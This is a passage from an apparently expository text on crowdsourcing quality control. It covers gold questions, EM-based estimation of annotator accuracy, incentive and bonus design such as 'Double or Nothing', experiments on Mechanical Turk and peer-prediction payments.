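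One fix is to make half the gold items "no", so that a worker who always says "yes" scores 50% and the full 40-point gap returns. This costs extra when "no" items are rare, because an expert would have to read about 50 random items, for $100, to find five of them. It is cheaper to alter "yes" items so that the correct answer becomes "no".

However, balanced gold does not meet Liu and colleagues' requirement that golden questions resemble the rest of the job. When nearly every item is "yes", workers may suspect that any obvious "no" is a test.

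Another repair is to score each type of answer separately. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, describe a worker by two numbers: α, the chance of answering "yes" when the truth is "yes", and β, the chance of answering "no" when the truth is "no". Someone who doesn't look at the items is as likely to say "yes" to one kind as to the other, which means that α = 1 − β. Raykar and Yu therefore score workers by

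*S* = (α + β − 1)²,

which is 0 for anyone answering without reading and 1 for a perfect worker. Here is how some workers would fare in a job where 90% of the items are "yes":

| Worker | α | β | Accuracy | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.64 |
| Always says "yes" | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Says "yes" nine times in ten, without reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 0 |
| Reads, but says "no" when in doubt | 0.7 | 0.95 | 72.5% | 0.42 |
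| Reads, but has the instructions backwards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.64 |

The fourth worker is less accurate than two people who never look at an item. The last worker scores as high as the careful one because the last worker's answers are just as informative once the requester knows to reverse them.

α and β often differ even for workers who do read the questions. Zheng and colleagues found that workers on the product pairs were good at recognising different products and poor at recognising identical ones. They explain that one visible difference is enough to show that two products are different, but a worker has to compare every feature to be sure that they are the same.

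Separate scores still need enough items of each type. Twenty gold items drawn at random from a job that is 90% "yes" contain two "no" items on average, and 12% of the time they contain none. That leaves the requester with too few "no" items to estimate β well. It makes sense to balance the gold items as far as possible and also report α and β separately.

### What gold items take away from the work

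Every gold item a worker answers takes time that could have gone to an item whose answer the requester doesn't know. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how best to divide that time. In their setting, each worker answers ℓ items, *k* of them gold, and the aim is to make the final estimates as accurate as possible.

They study numerical estimates, such as prices. Worker *j*'s answer to item *i* is

*x*ᵢⱼ = μᵢ + *b*ⱼ + noise,

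where μᵢ is the true value, *b*ⱼ is the worker's bias, meaning how far they overestimate or underestimate on average, and the noise has variance σ². They compare two ways of combining the answers.

The two-stage method estimates each worker's bias as their average error on the gold items. It then subtracts that bias from the worker's other answers and averages the corrected answers to each item. If each ordinary item gets *r* answers, the mean squared error is

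(σ²/*r*) × (1 + 1/*k*).

The 1/*k* term is the penalty for not knowing the biases exactly. More gold questions reduce this penalty but also reduce *r*, and the two effects balance when *k* is about √ℓ.

For a worker with time for 100 answers, the best number of gold items is nine, but anything from 5 to 15 keeps the error within 4% of the lowest possible. The error is 65% above that minimum with one gold item and 67% above it with 50. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best number rises to about 15.

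The joint method estimates the workers' biases and the true values together, using the ordinary items as well as the gold. Comparing workers' answers to shared items shows how their biases differ, so gold items are needed only to detect a bias that all the workers share, and a handful is enough for that. The best number of gold items per worker, *k*, is then about ℓ/√*N*, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and *N* is the number of ordinary items. With 100 answers per worker and 2,000 items, that is about two gold items each. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived the formula for jobs with as many workers as items, so it is only a rough guide here.

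The joint method depends heavily on having the right model. In one simulation, the workers were biased but the model used to analyse their answers assumed no bias. The joint method needed almost half of each worker's answers to be on gold questions, and it still did worse than the two-stage method. The two-stage method's best *k* stayed close to the prediction.

They also tried both methods on real estimates. In one dataset, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games. Their predictions had no shared bias but varying amounts of noise. The theory predicted the best *k* well for football. For prices it predicted too few gold items, although using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly.

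Their rule of thumb is to use the joint method if the model fits, with just enough gold items to fix a shared bias. If the requester doubts the model, the two-stage method with about √ℓ gold items is safer.

The rule has limits for a requester in the running example. Its proofs cover quantities, not yes/no answers. It is also meant to make the final estimates accurate, and two gold items per worker give very little evidence about whom to pay or dismiss. The nine gold items are close to the ten in the table of pass rates only by coincidence.

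### Estimating accuracy without any gold

An older method related to the joint method works for categories. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers made mistakes in patients' records when the patient's true response was unavailable. Its model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the worker is to give each answer for each possible truth. For yes/no items, the table reduces to α and β.

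If the requester knew the true answers, α and β would be easy to calculate. If the requester knew α and β, the true answers would be easy to estimate. Expectation–maximisation (EM) starts with neither and alternates between the two:

1. For each item, take the share of workers who said "yes" as a first guess at the probability that the truth is "yes".
2. Estimate each worker's α as the share of "yes" items to which they said "yes", counting an item with a probability of 0.8 as eight-tenths of a "yes" item. Estimate β in the same way from the "no" items, and estimate the overall proportion of "yes" items, *q*.
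3. Recalculate the probability for each item. The odds of "yes" start at *q*/(1 − *q*). Each worker who said "yes" multiplies them by α/(1 − β), and each worker who said "no" multiplies them by (1 − α)/β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 workers in the running example guess, that each item has three careful workers and two guessers, and that half the items are "yes". After step 2, a worker's estimated accuracy is the average share of the five votes on an item, including their own, that agree with theirs. This is about 0.73 for a careful worker and 0.60 for a guesser, which are both wrong but correctly rank careful workers above guessers.

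If two careful workers say "yes" to an item and the third careful worker and both guessers say "no", the majority label is "no". In step 3, the careful "yes" votes multiply the odds of "yes" by (0.73/0.27)² ≈ 7 and the "no" votes divide them by about 6, so "yes" is already slightly ahead. Later rounds move the accuracy estimates towards 0.9 for the careful workers and 0.5 for the guessers, so the guessers' votes have less and less effect and the odds of "yes" approach 9 to 1. Over the whole job, counting only the careful workers' votes would leave about 56 wrong labels, compared with 164 for a simple majority. The requester would get most of that improvement without paying for an expert.

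*A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) calls the version of the model with α and β "two-coin" and the version that assumes α = β "one-coin". Using fewer numbers per worker can be an advantage. For items with L possible answers, the full model needs L(L − 1) numbers per worker, or 12 when there are four answers, and according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) this often leads to overfitting on small datasets.

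But the one-coin version easily goes wrong when lazy workers all give the same answer. Suppose three of the five workers on each item always say "yes", and the correct answer is "no" for half the items. The first round rates those three at 0.80 and the two careful workers at 0.66, because the three always agree with each other. The two-coin version gives the three an α of 1 and a β of 0, so α/(1 − β) is 1 and their votes don't change the odds.

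### When inference does nearly as well as gold

Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods of combining answers on five datasets. No method was best on all of them, but Dawid and Skene's, the oldest of the statistical models, was among the most reliable for yes/no and multiple-choice items. Compared with majority voting, it raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.7% on the product pairs, which had three answers each, and from 93.3% to 96.0% on a set of positive and negative texts with 20 answers each. It raised accuracy by seven points on one of the two datasets with more than two options and did not raise it on the other.

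They then tested how much gold would help. Starting the Dawid–Skene method from each worker's score on 20 known items raised its accuracy by 0.3 points on the product pairs and lowered it by 0.1 points on the texts. Treating some items in the job as gold also brought no significant gain on the texts. Each text had 20 answers, enough to tell which workers are reliable without gold. The product pairs had more to gain because they had only three answers each. The running example has five answers per item, so it is closer to the product pairs.

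These comparisons measure the accuracy of the final labels. They do not show that a requester can do without known answers when deciding whom to pay or when looking for a mistake that most of the crowd shares.

According to University of Washington lecture slides, which credit a blog by Ipeirotis, gold is usually unnecessary, but it helps when each worker has given fewer than 20 answers, when the average worker does really poor work, or when one answer is much more common than the others. The first exception doesn't apply to the running example, where each worker gives 100 answers, but it is common on marketplaces. Zheng and colleagues found that most workers in their datasets answered only a few items, while a few workers answered a great many.

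### When most workers are careless

Inference from agreement fails if there are so few careful workers that no two of them answer the same item. Suppose that 80 of the 100 workers guess, and each item has one careful worker and four guessers. A guesser agrees with anyone half the time, so every pair of workers who share an item agrees half the time, and no method can tell from the answers who is careful.

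Checking against gold items still works because it compares each worker with the truth. If passing takes at least eight correct answers out of ten, about 19 of the 20 careful workers and four of the 80 guessers would pass. The requester could then collect more answers from those who passed, or keep the gold items' labels fixed while running EM, as Zheng and colleagues did, so that the known answers constrain the estimates.

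Even with more careful workers, the Dawid–Skene model needs an assumption to rule out the mirror-image solution in which everyone who looks right is wrong. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual choices, which are that every worker, the average worker, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. The model also assumes that workers' errors are independent, so coordinated answers distort its estimates. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that Dawid and Skene's method can lose accuracy when its model is wrong, whereas majority voting is robust.

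In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff simulated crowds with rising numbers of careless workers to test these methods. The simulated workers rated how relevant 200 documents were to a search, using a five-point scale, and each document got at least five ratings. Honest workers were right 65% of the time on average. Of the "spammers", 40% answered at random, 40% mostly repeated one or two answers, and 20% answered honestly on some questions and randomly on the rest.

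With only good workers, majority voting was right 84% of the time and EM 83.7%. Once spammers joined, EM did better until they made up about 60% of the crowd, after which majority voting did better. EM gained most when the careless workers repeated the same answers, because their mistakes were then consistent and the algorithm learned to discount them.

The simulated gold test used questions with known answers for 30% of the total and rejected anyone who got fewer than half of them right. When 50% of workers were spammers, a set of alternative methods was 9% more accurate than the gold test with majority voting, and it needed fewer judgments. These methods removed the worst worker, replaced their answers, and re-estimated the truth before removing the next. They identified random spammers by the size of their errors, because honest workers on a five-point scale tend to miss by one point,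 and repeaters by recurring patterns in their answers.

Much of the gold test's weakness comes from the pass mark and the number of gold items. If workers must get three of six gold items right, someone choosing at random among five options passes about 10% of the time, while an honest worker who is 65% accurate fails about 12% of the time. Vuurens and colleagues tested only this design and assumed that more gold items would work better but cost more. Their simulation also somewhat favoured their own methods, because they built the simulated spammers from the patterns those methods look for.

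Vuurens and colleagues also had a small amount of real data, 850 judgments by 33 workers on Mechanical Turk. Their methods rejected 13 workers, who had agreed with the majority 31% of the time on average, and kept 20, who had agreed with it 72% of the time. They had no expert answers for these documents, so the test confirms only that the methods remove people who disagree with the crowd, as they were designed to do.

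## Setting pay so that careful work is worth the worker's while

A requester who dismisses careless workers still has to replace their answers. Basing pay on how workers do on the checks can prevent some careless answers, because a worker who could lose money by guessing has a reason to read the items.

### The effort condition

Suppose the requester checks each answer with probability *p* and pays a bonus *b* for every checked answer that is right. A careful worker in the running example expects to earn *p* × *b* × 0.9 an answer and gives up *c* = $0.05 in effort. A guesser expects *p* × *b* × 0.5 and gives up nothing. Careful work is at least as attractive as guessing if

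*p* × *b* × Δ ≥ *c*.

With a gap Δ of 0.4, *p* × *b* must be at least $0.125. A requester who checks 5% of answers needs a bonus of $2.50, and one who checks 1% needs $12.50. The crowd's expected pay is $1,125 in both cases.

The check rate does change the expert's bill and the amount of luck in each worker's earnings. The table shows both for careful workers who give 100 answers each and expect $11.25:

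| Check rate | Bonus per checked right answer | Expert cost | Standard deviation of a worker's pay | Careful workers who earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.125 | $4,000 | $0.38 | None |
| 12.5% | $1.00 | $500 | $3.16 | Almost none |
| 5% | $2.50 | $200 | $5.18 | 1% |
| 1% | $12.50 | $40 | $11.80 | 40% |

Only $500 of the $1,125 compensates the workers for their effort. The other $625 is what 100 guessers would collect, and careful workers must earn that much beyond compensation for their effort, or they would do better to guess. Fines would remove this extra expense. If a requester checked every answer, paid 6.25 cents for a right one and took 6.25 cents for a wrong one, guessers would earn nothing on average and careful workers would earn five cents an answer. But Shah and Zhou (2016) point out in *Double or Nothing* that crowdsourcing platforms let requesters pay workers but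 not fine them, a kind of restriction economists call limited liability.

The figure of $0.125 also assumes that the only alternative to care is pure guessing. The worker who glances at each item, at a cost of one cent, is right 65% of the time and nets $0.071 an answer at $0.125, while careful workers and guessers both net $0.0625. To make care as good as glancing, *p* × *b* has to rise to $0.16, which raises the crowd's expected pay to $1,440. The requester has to make careful work pay at least as well as the most profitable shortcut, which may not be the most obvious one.

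The bonus a worker needs also depends on skill. Someone who gets only 70% right when trying has a gap of 20 points and needs $0.25. A bonus just large enough to motivate the best workers gives weaker workers no reason to try.

Errors by the expert have the same effect as a smaller gap. If the expert is right 90.9% of the time, *p* × *b* has to be about $0.15 and total pay is about $1,260. If the expert is right 60.8% of the time, *p* × *b* has to be $0.58 and total pay is nearly $3,400. A poor expert can therefore add far more to the workers' wages than the requester pays in expert fees.

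### Rare checks and large bonuses

The condition depends only on the product of *p* and *b*, so the cheapest plan seems to be checking almost nothing and offering a very large bonus. The economist Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion about law enforcement in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968). Police and courts cost money, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing, because other people receive what the offender loses. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a society can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine and deter the same number of offences for less. The loss to society is then smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the penalty is high enough to make up for it.

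In the running example, the expert plays the role of the police. Lowering the check rate from 5% to 1% saves $160 and leaves expected pay unchanged. But several factors that Becker could set aside, or that work differently for fines, weigh against lowering the rate here.

A worker who dislikes risk values a 1% chance of a $12.50 bonus at less than 12.5 cents, so the requester has to offer more than the formula suggests, and expected pay goes up as checks become rarer. By contrast, Becker argues that the case for rare, heavy penalties is even stronger when offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a ruinous fine frightens them more than a frequent small one. Risk might not matter much for a single small task. Shah and Zhou argue that people who do tens or hundreds of tasks a day soon earn close to their average, and can be treated as indifferent to risk. That is reasonable at a 5%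 check rate, but at 1%, two in five careful workers would finish a whole job worth $5 of their effort and receive nothing.

A low check rate also makes honest mistakes expensive. A careful worker gets one checked answer in ten wrong, and at a 1% check rate that mistake costs $12.50, which may be the only bonus the worker could have earned on the job. The worker can't tell whether the cause was bad luck or an unfair requester.

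Workers may also doubt that the bonus will arrive. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, build such doubts into their model of a worker, who chooses a level of quality *q* to maximise

*w* × Pr(base | *q*) + *b* × Pr(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*).

Here *w* is the base pay, *c*(*q*) is the cost of producing quality *q*, and the two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of getting each payment. If workers think the requester will honour only half the bonuses it owes, the bonus or the check rate has to double. Workers are likely to doubt the requester more as the bonus grows. Becker noted that judges and juries may hesitate to convict when the punishment is severe, and a requester that owes $12.50 for each right answer has a similar motive to find fault with it. A requester that cannot commit to a check rate in advance is also tempted to skip checks, since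 checking finished work costs it money and brings it no benefit.

Finally, budgets and platforms limit how large a bonus can be, and Liu and colleagues build such a limit into their own model. If the largest possible bonus is *B*, the lowest workable check rate is

*p* = *c* / (Δ × *B*).

With a $1 cap in the running example, the minimum checking rate is 0.05 / (0.4 × 1) = 12.5%. The requester has to check 1,250 answers, which means 250 items and $500 for the expert. If workers can glance, the minimum rises to 16%, and if they also believe the requester will pay only half the time, it rises to 32%. So how rare checks can be depends more on the cap than on the price of an expert.

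### Paying for several answers together

The extra $625 in the running example arises because a guesser gets half the bonuses. The requester can reduce it by paying one larger bonus only when several answers are all right, since few guessers will get them all.

Suppose the requester checks ten of each worker's 100 answers. The requester could pay a separate bonus of $1.25 for each right answer among the ten, or a single bonus to anyone who gets at least eight right. A careful worker passes 93% of the time and a guesser 5% of the time, so a single bonus of $5.71 is enough to cover the $5 difference in effort. The careful worker then expects to earn $5.31 instead of $11.25, and the crowd costs $531.

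Shah and Zhou go further in this direction. They add an option to skip any item, marked "I'm not sure", because workers who have to answer everything fill the data with guesses. The requester chooses a confidence threshold *T* and wants workers to answer when they think they are more than *T* likely to be right, and otherwise to skip. The worker's bonus depends on *G* gold items hidden in the task, and the requester calculates it as follows:

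1. Start with the maximum bonus multiplied by *T* to the power *G*.
2. For each gold item the worker answered correctly, multiply the bonus by 1/*T*.
3. For each gold item the worker skipped, leave the bonus unchanged.
4. If the worker answered any gold item wrongly, pay no bonus.

In their example, *T* is ½, there are three gold items and the maximum is 80 cents. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer. Three right answers earn 80 cents, two right answers and a skip earn 40 cents, and any wrong answer reduces the bonus to zero.

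Under this rule, if a worker thinks an answer has probability *q* of being right, giving it multiplies the expected bonus by *q*/*T*, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering is therefore better exactly when *q* is greater than *T*. The worker does not know which items are gold, so the same reasoning applies to all of them. On yes/no items, *T* must be above ½ because a guess is right half the time. When Shah and Zhou asked workers whether photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, they used a threshold of two-thirds, so each right answer raised the bonus by 50%.

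### Why the rule is the only one of its kind

Many payment rules encourage workers to skip items they are unsure of. One additive rule divides the maximum bonus equally among the gold items and pays the full share for a right answer, a fraction *T* of it for a skip, and nothing for a wrong answer. Shah and Zhou add a "no free lunch" condition: a worker who gets every attempted gold item wrong must receive the minimum payment. The additive rule fails this condition because a worker who skips two of three gold items and gets the third wrong still earns a bonus for the skips. Shah and Zhou prove that their rule is the only one that meets this condition and gives workers a strict incentive to skip and answer as the requester wants.

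The proof starts from a worker whose confidence in an answer is exactly *T*. This worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever happened on the other gold items, so

*T* × (pay if right) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped).

By the no-free-lunch condition, a worker who got one gold item wrong and skipped the rest gets nothing. If the worker had answered one of the skipped items instead, the equation requires a weighted average of the two possible payments to be zero as well. Since payments cannot be negative, both must be zero. Repeating the argument for each remaining item shows that a single wrong answer always reduces the bonus to zero. With "pay if wrong" equal to zero, the equation becomes (pay if right) = (pay if skipped) / *T*, so each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*.

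The mild condition thus leads to a severe rule, and the argument depends on limited liability. Shah and Zhou also show that a requester must pay more than the minimum to workers who skip every item. If skipping everything earned only the minimum, workers would have nothing to lose by guessing, so no payment rule could get them to skip items they don't know.

This rule pays random guessers the least of all the rules that encourage honest skipping. In the 80-cent example, someone who guesses at random on yes/no items earns an average of 10 cents, compared with 40 cents under the additive rule. Each additional gold item halves the guesser's average pay under this rule.

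### What the rule does to honest workers

The theory concerns which items a worker answers, given what the worker knows. It leaves out the effort of working carefully, so a requester still has to set the maximum bonus high enough to make reading worthwhile. The table compares the three ways of paying for ten checked answers, each with the smallest bonus that makes careful work as attractive as not trying. For the skipping rule, *T* is 0.75, and the careful worker answers every item.

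| Payment rule | Largest bonus | Careful worker expects | Guesser expects | Careful workers who earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 for each right answer | $12.50 | $11.25 | $6.25 | Almost none |
| One bonus for eight or more right | $5.71 | $5.31 | $0.31 | 7% |
| "Double or Nothing", answering everything | $17.10 | $5.96 | $0.02 | 65% |

The last row shows why this rule needs workers who can tell which answers they don't know. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A worker who is certain of 80% of the items and has no idea about the other 20% would also be 90% accurate if they guessed on the unclear ones. But this worker can skip those items, so they always receive something and need a maximum bonus of only $9.22 to make the effort worthwhile.

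Real workers fall somewhere between these two cases. People can be confidently wrong, as with the phone cases in the search study by Le and colleagues, and a worker who misread those instructions would lose the entire bonus without feeling unsure. If a gold answer were wrong, every worker who answered that item correctly would also lose the entire bonus. The rule therefore needs much cleaner gold answers than separate bonuses do.

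Shah and Zhou have a version for workers who dislike risk, which applies the same multiplication to the worker's satisfaction from money instead of to the money itself. If satisfaction grows with the square root of pay, the 80-cent bonus starts at 1.25 cents and quadruples with each right answer. Workers who dislike risk would then face a steeper gamble, and requesters would need to know how workers feel about risk, which in practice they don't.

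### The "Double or Nothing" experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk between June and October 2013, with nine tasks that included naming dog breeds, reading licence plates and transcribing audio clips. Each task had three groups of 35 workers, for 945 completed tasks in total. The first group got a bonus for every correct answer on a gold item, the second got the skip option with the multiplying bonus, and the third also stated how sure they were. In the bridge task, which had three gold items, the ordinary bonus was five cents for each correct answer, while the multiplying bonus started at 5.9 cents and could reach about 20 cents.

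Workers with the skip option made far fewer errors on the items they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. Some of that improvement comes simply from people skipping items they would have got wrong. A fairer test is whether combining several workers' answers gives better final labels. Shah and Zhou took majority votes among three to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. The skipping version gave fewer errors in most cases, and in many of them at least halved the errors.

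This is encouraging evidence for combining a skip option with a multiplying bonus, but not for the payment rule in particular. The comparison group had neither, and no group had a skip option with ordinary pay, so an "I'm not sure" button might produce most of the gain by itself. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and say that workers who use a rule for only a few minutes, for small sums, will not fully understand it. They would not expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much. They say the mathematical guarantee matters later, once workers have had time to look for ways to beat the system.

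### Workers who know the pass mark

Pass marks give experienced workers a target. The pass rates in the previous section are for workers whose accuracy is fixed, and for them more checks quickly reduce the effect of luck. With a pass mark of 80%, a worker who is 90% accurate fails 7% of the time on ten checks but only 0.08% of the time on 100.

A worker who knows the payment rule can gain by letting accuracy fall below 90%. Suppose the requester checks all 100 answers and pays $8 to anyone with at least 80 right. Reading every item takes $5 worth of effort and almost guarantees the bonus. A worker who is indifferent to risk does best by reading 91 items and guessing the other nine, which saves 45 cents of effort and lowers the expected bonus by about 16 cents. Accuracy drops to about 86%, and the chance of missing the bonus rises to about 2%, some 25 times the chance when reading every item.

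More checking makes the problem worse in one respect, because luck matters less and the worker can safely go closer to the pass mark. Suppose the worker gives 1,000 answers, all checked, for an $80 bonus with a pass mark of 800. The best accuracy for the worker falls to about 83%. The chance of failing is still around 0.65%, whereas a worker who stayed at 90% would practically never fail.

Liu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. In their model, the annotator receives base pay plus a bonus if an estimate of effort from *n* gold items passes a test. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as *n* grew. But the annotator chooses effort after learning the contract, and drifts toward the pass mark as the test becomes more precise. To keep the annotator at the desired effort, the company has to move the mark closer to that level, which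 leaves even an annotator who does exactly what the company wants in some danger of failing. Under the best contract, the variance then shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(*n* log *n*).

Because the company can't see effort directly, it incurs a loss, but the upper bound on that loss falls as the number of gold items grows. Going from 100 gold items to 10,000 cuts the bound by a factor of about 14, so extra checks always help, but with steadily smaller returns. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which no contract makes the loss shrink faster than this bound.

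The theorem assumes that annotators dislike risk, that there are limits on pay, and that each further bit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The assumption about risk matters most, because a single gold item is enough for an annotator who is indifferent to risk, as Liu and colleagues note. This is Becker's rare check in another form. The theorem describes how fast the noise falls as *n* becomes large, but does not give its size at the 10 or 20 checks that most requesters can afford. Liu and colleagues' Prolific experiment compared types of gold item, so it did not test this prediction.

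Requesters should be careful about announcing an exact pass mark well below the quality they want. Paying a separate bonus for each right answer avoids the problem, since every additional right answer earns the worker the same amount, but it brings back the $625 paid for lucky answers.

### Experiments with performance pay

Ho and colleagues ran a series of randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk to test whether bonuses improve work. In the first, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. All of them saw the same description and accepted the task for $0.50 before learning about any bonus. Because the bonus could not affect who took part, and nobody received feedback while working, any difference between the groups had to come from the pay.

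Workers caught 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus when they could earn $1 for finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also caught 1.3 more, but the conditional bonus was cheaper, at an average total of $0.97 a worker compared with $1.50.

Ho and colleagues suggest that unconditional money improved the work because ordinary pay on Mechanical Turk already depends on quality. A requester can reject a submission, and the worker then loses the base pay and gets a lower approval rating, which other requesters use to select workers. To test this explanation, they told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base pay, and the first mistake was near the top of the article. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

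Limited liability prevents requesters from fining workers, but the threat of rejection has a similar effect. The bonus in the effort condition therefore has to cover only the part of the cost of effort that fear of rejection does not.

The size of the bonus mattered, as the condition predicts. A five-cent bonus had little or no effect, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar. Ho and colleagues use this to explain disappointing results in two earlier studies. One had offered a bonus of three cents on top of 30 cents, which was probably too little to notice. The other had compared bonuses from four to 32 cents on a base of one cent, so perhaps even the smallest bonus got workers to try as hard as the largest did.

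The pass mark mattered less. Requiring workers to find either 25% or 75% of the mistakes found by others led them to find a little over one more mistake, although the evidence for the 25% mark was weaker. But requiring 100% produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

In one comparison, some workers had to find at least five mistakes in an article, and others at least 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were roughly the same, but workers with the relative target found 1.9 more. Those workers did not know how many mistakes there were, so they could not tell when they had done enough. This fits the idea that people aim for a pass mark when they know it. But the workers with the fixed target had not stopped reading earlier in the article, so other explanations remain open. A target defined by other workers'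 results is a first step towards paying workers by rank.

In the second task, workers judged whether the two images in each of 20 pairs were identical, and those who got at least 80% right earned a $1 bonus. Someone guessing at random would reach 80% less than 1% of the time. Each payment scheme had 200 workers, and the conditional bonus beat every alternative, including $1.50 with no conditions.

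### Tasks that effort cannot improve

Two further tasks showed no such benefit. In one, 220 workers copied out handwritten text, and those without a bonus already averaged 95.2% accuracy. In the other, 400 workers transcribed recordings of people with strong accents. Accuracy without a bonus was only 75.4%, which left room for improvement. But three bonus targets made no significant difference, probably because most workers could not make out the words however hard they listened.

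In these tasks, Δ in the effort condition is close to zero, so any affordable bonus would fail to satisfy the condition and be wasted. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at flat pay and plotting accuracy against the time each worker took. In proofreading, each additional minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and in image comparison with 0.17 more correct answers. In the two transcription tasks, time and quality were not significantly related.

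The pilot is cheap and worth doing, but the relationship between time spent and quality can be misleading. Conscientious people may both take longer and be better at the task, and workers who struggle may take longer and still do badly. Four tasks are also too few to establish the rule.

None of these experiments combined rare checks with very large bonuses. In the proofreading and image tasks the researchers judged the whole piece of work, and in the transcription tasks they checked half. The results suggest that workers respond to a meaningful bonus when effort can help, but they give little evidence on whether a 1% chance of $12.50 would work as well as the formula implies.

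### Showing workers the gold

A requester can also tell workers that an item was gold after they answer it, and explain the right answer. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared this "visible gold" with several pay schemes in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. Workers drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs with one to 14 faces each. The researchers scored each box by how much it overlapped with the correct one, counting a missed face as zero. After a gold photograph, workers saw their score, the faces they had missed and the correct boxes beside their own.

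| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary flat pay, no visible gold | 73.7 |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Small flat payment, then a bonus for each face labelled correctly | 59.5 |
| One visible gold photograph for every four others, with a warning for poor work | 75.5 |
| The same, with a bonus for good work instead of the warning | 74.7 |
| Improved version, with bonuses, blocking and a running score on screen | 79.3 |

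The per-face bonus did surprisingly poorly, given that all the schemes offered about four cents a face. On the effort condition alone, it should have done well, because pay depended on every correct face. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers would not do extra work for a payment that was not guaranteed, even from a requester with a 99% approval rate. The experiment also could not rule out that the low advertised price attracted workers who expected a quick job.

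Basic visible gold improved results by only 1.8 points, and replacing the warning with a bonus made no significant difference. The improved version did much better, but it changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them was responsible. It gave workers more gold photographs early on and fewer later, and extra ones after a failure. It showed workers which quality tier they were in and paid bonuses for reaching the higher tiers. It also removed workers who failed three gold photographs in a row and had a low average score.

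The sample also limits what other requesters can expect. The workers came from a pool of about 8,000 who had already qualified for this kind of task, so there were few outright guessers to discourage. When gold is visible, workers also learn which items are gold and can tell others.

### Incentive, feedback or filtering

Checks can improve data because workers try harder, because they learn what the requester wants, or because careless people leave. The reason affects what a requester should buy. Suppose 40 of the 100 workers in the running example are guessing. If a bonus persuades them to read the items, the requester does not need to replace them. If the requester relies on filtering, ten checks with a pass mark of eight will remove about 38 guessers and four careful workers, and the requester will have to buy 4,200 answers again from new workers, some of whom may also guess. Feedback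 will not persuade a determined guesser to try harder, but it could correct a conscientious worker who counts phone cases as phones.

The proofreading experiment is the clearest evidence that incentives work by themselves, because Ho and colleagues assigned bonuses after workers had accepted the task and gave no feedback. The evidence for feedback is weaker because every version of visible gold that Hettiachchi and colleagues tested came with a warning or a bonus, so none shows the effect of the explanations alone. Filtering also began before they had blocked anyone. Many workers in the visible-gold groups left after a few photographs, which the researchers attribute to the quality checks. The remaining workers maintained their quality over time, while quality declined in the group without gold.

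Filtering can also act as an incentive. At $0.125 for each right answer, a careful worker in the running example is left with $0.0625 an answer after accounting for effort. Someone who expects to give the same requester another 1,000 answers would therefore lose $62.50 if dismissed, far more than they could lose under a $1 bonus cap. The $625 that looked like waste on a single job makes the threat of dismissal effective over many jobs, but only for workers who expect to return.

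A requester with a large job can separate the three effects cheaply by following Ho and colleagues' design. After workers accept the task, the requester can randomly assign them to be offered a bonus, shown the answers to gold items, both, or neither, while blocking nobody during the trial. With 25 workers in each group giving 100 answers, a ten-point difference in accuracy would be easy to see. If feedback accounts for most of the gain, rewriting the instructions may help more than raising the bonus.

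## Using other workers' answers to stretch a few checks

With a $1 cap on bonuses, the requester in the running example needs to pay an expert $500 to read 250 items. Peer prediction, which pays workers by comparing their answers with one another, uses only answers that the requester already has. Researchers disagree about whether such payments reduce or increase the number of expert checks a requester needs.

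### Paying workers to agree

The simplest version is output agreement, the rule behind the ESP Game. For each answer, the requester picks at random another worker who answered the same item and pays a bonus if the two match. Suppose everyone else is careful. A careful worker then matches 82% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so the bonus has to be at least 0.05 / 0.32, or 15.6 cents, to make care worthwhile. Liu and Chen (2016), in *Learning to Incentivize*, give the general formula,

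*b* = *c* / ((2*a* − 1) × Δ),

where *a* is the accuracy of careful work and *c* its cost. The factor 2*a* − 1 is the one by which an imperfect expert shrinks the accuracy gap. For payment purposes, a careful co-worker is a 90% accurate expert whose answers the requester has already bought.

At 15.6 cents a match, a careful crowd expects to earn $1,281. That is $156 more than it would earn if a perfect expert checked everything, but this method has no expert fees. Comparing each answer with the majority of the other four lowers the bonus to about 13.2 cents and the cost to about $1,194, counting a two-two split as a match for either answer. Liu and Chen prove that this group comparison costs less whenever enough workers answer each item.

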